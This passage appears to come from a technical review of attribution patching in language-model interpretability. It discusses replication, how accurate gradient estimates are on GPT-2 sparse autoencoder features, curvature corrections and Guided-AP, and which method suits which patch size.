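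No independent replication of either paper seems to exist yet. The closest work is *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), which applies the one-step and multi-step formulas to mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many small networks. It calls its versions adaptations and does not rerun the original tests.

On the available evidence, the best tool depends mainly on the size of the patch. For small patches, the gradient is usually enough. Zhang and Wang patched individual features of GPT-2's residual stream, extracted with a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into simpler parts), and found that attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects. For neurons patched after their activation function, a curvature correction removed only 2% to 7% of an already small error. If thousands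 of components have small errors of the same sign, Guided-AP can reduce these errors with little extra computation. A single curvature correction works for moderate patches, where the quadratic term is much smaller than the first-order estimate. For large patches, adding that term is unsafe, and the multi-step correction takes longer than patching the component and measuring its effect.
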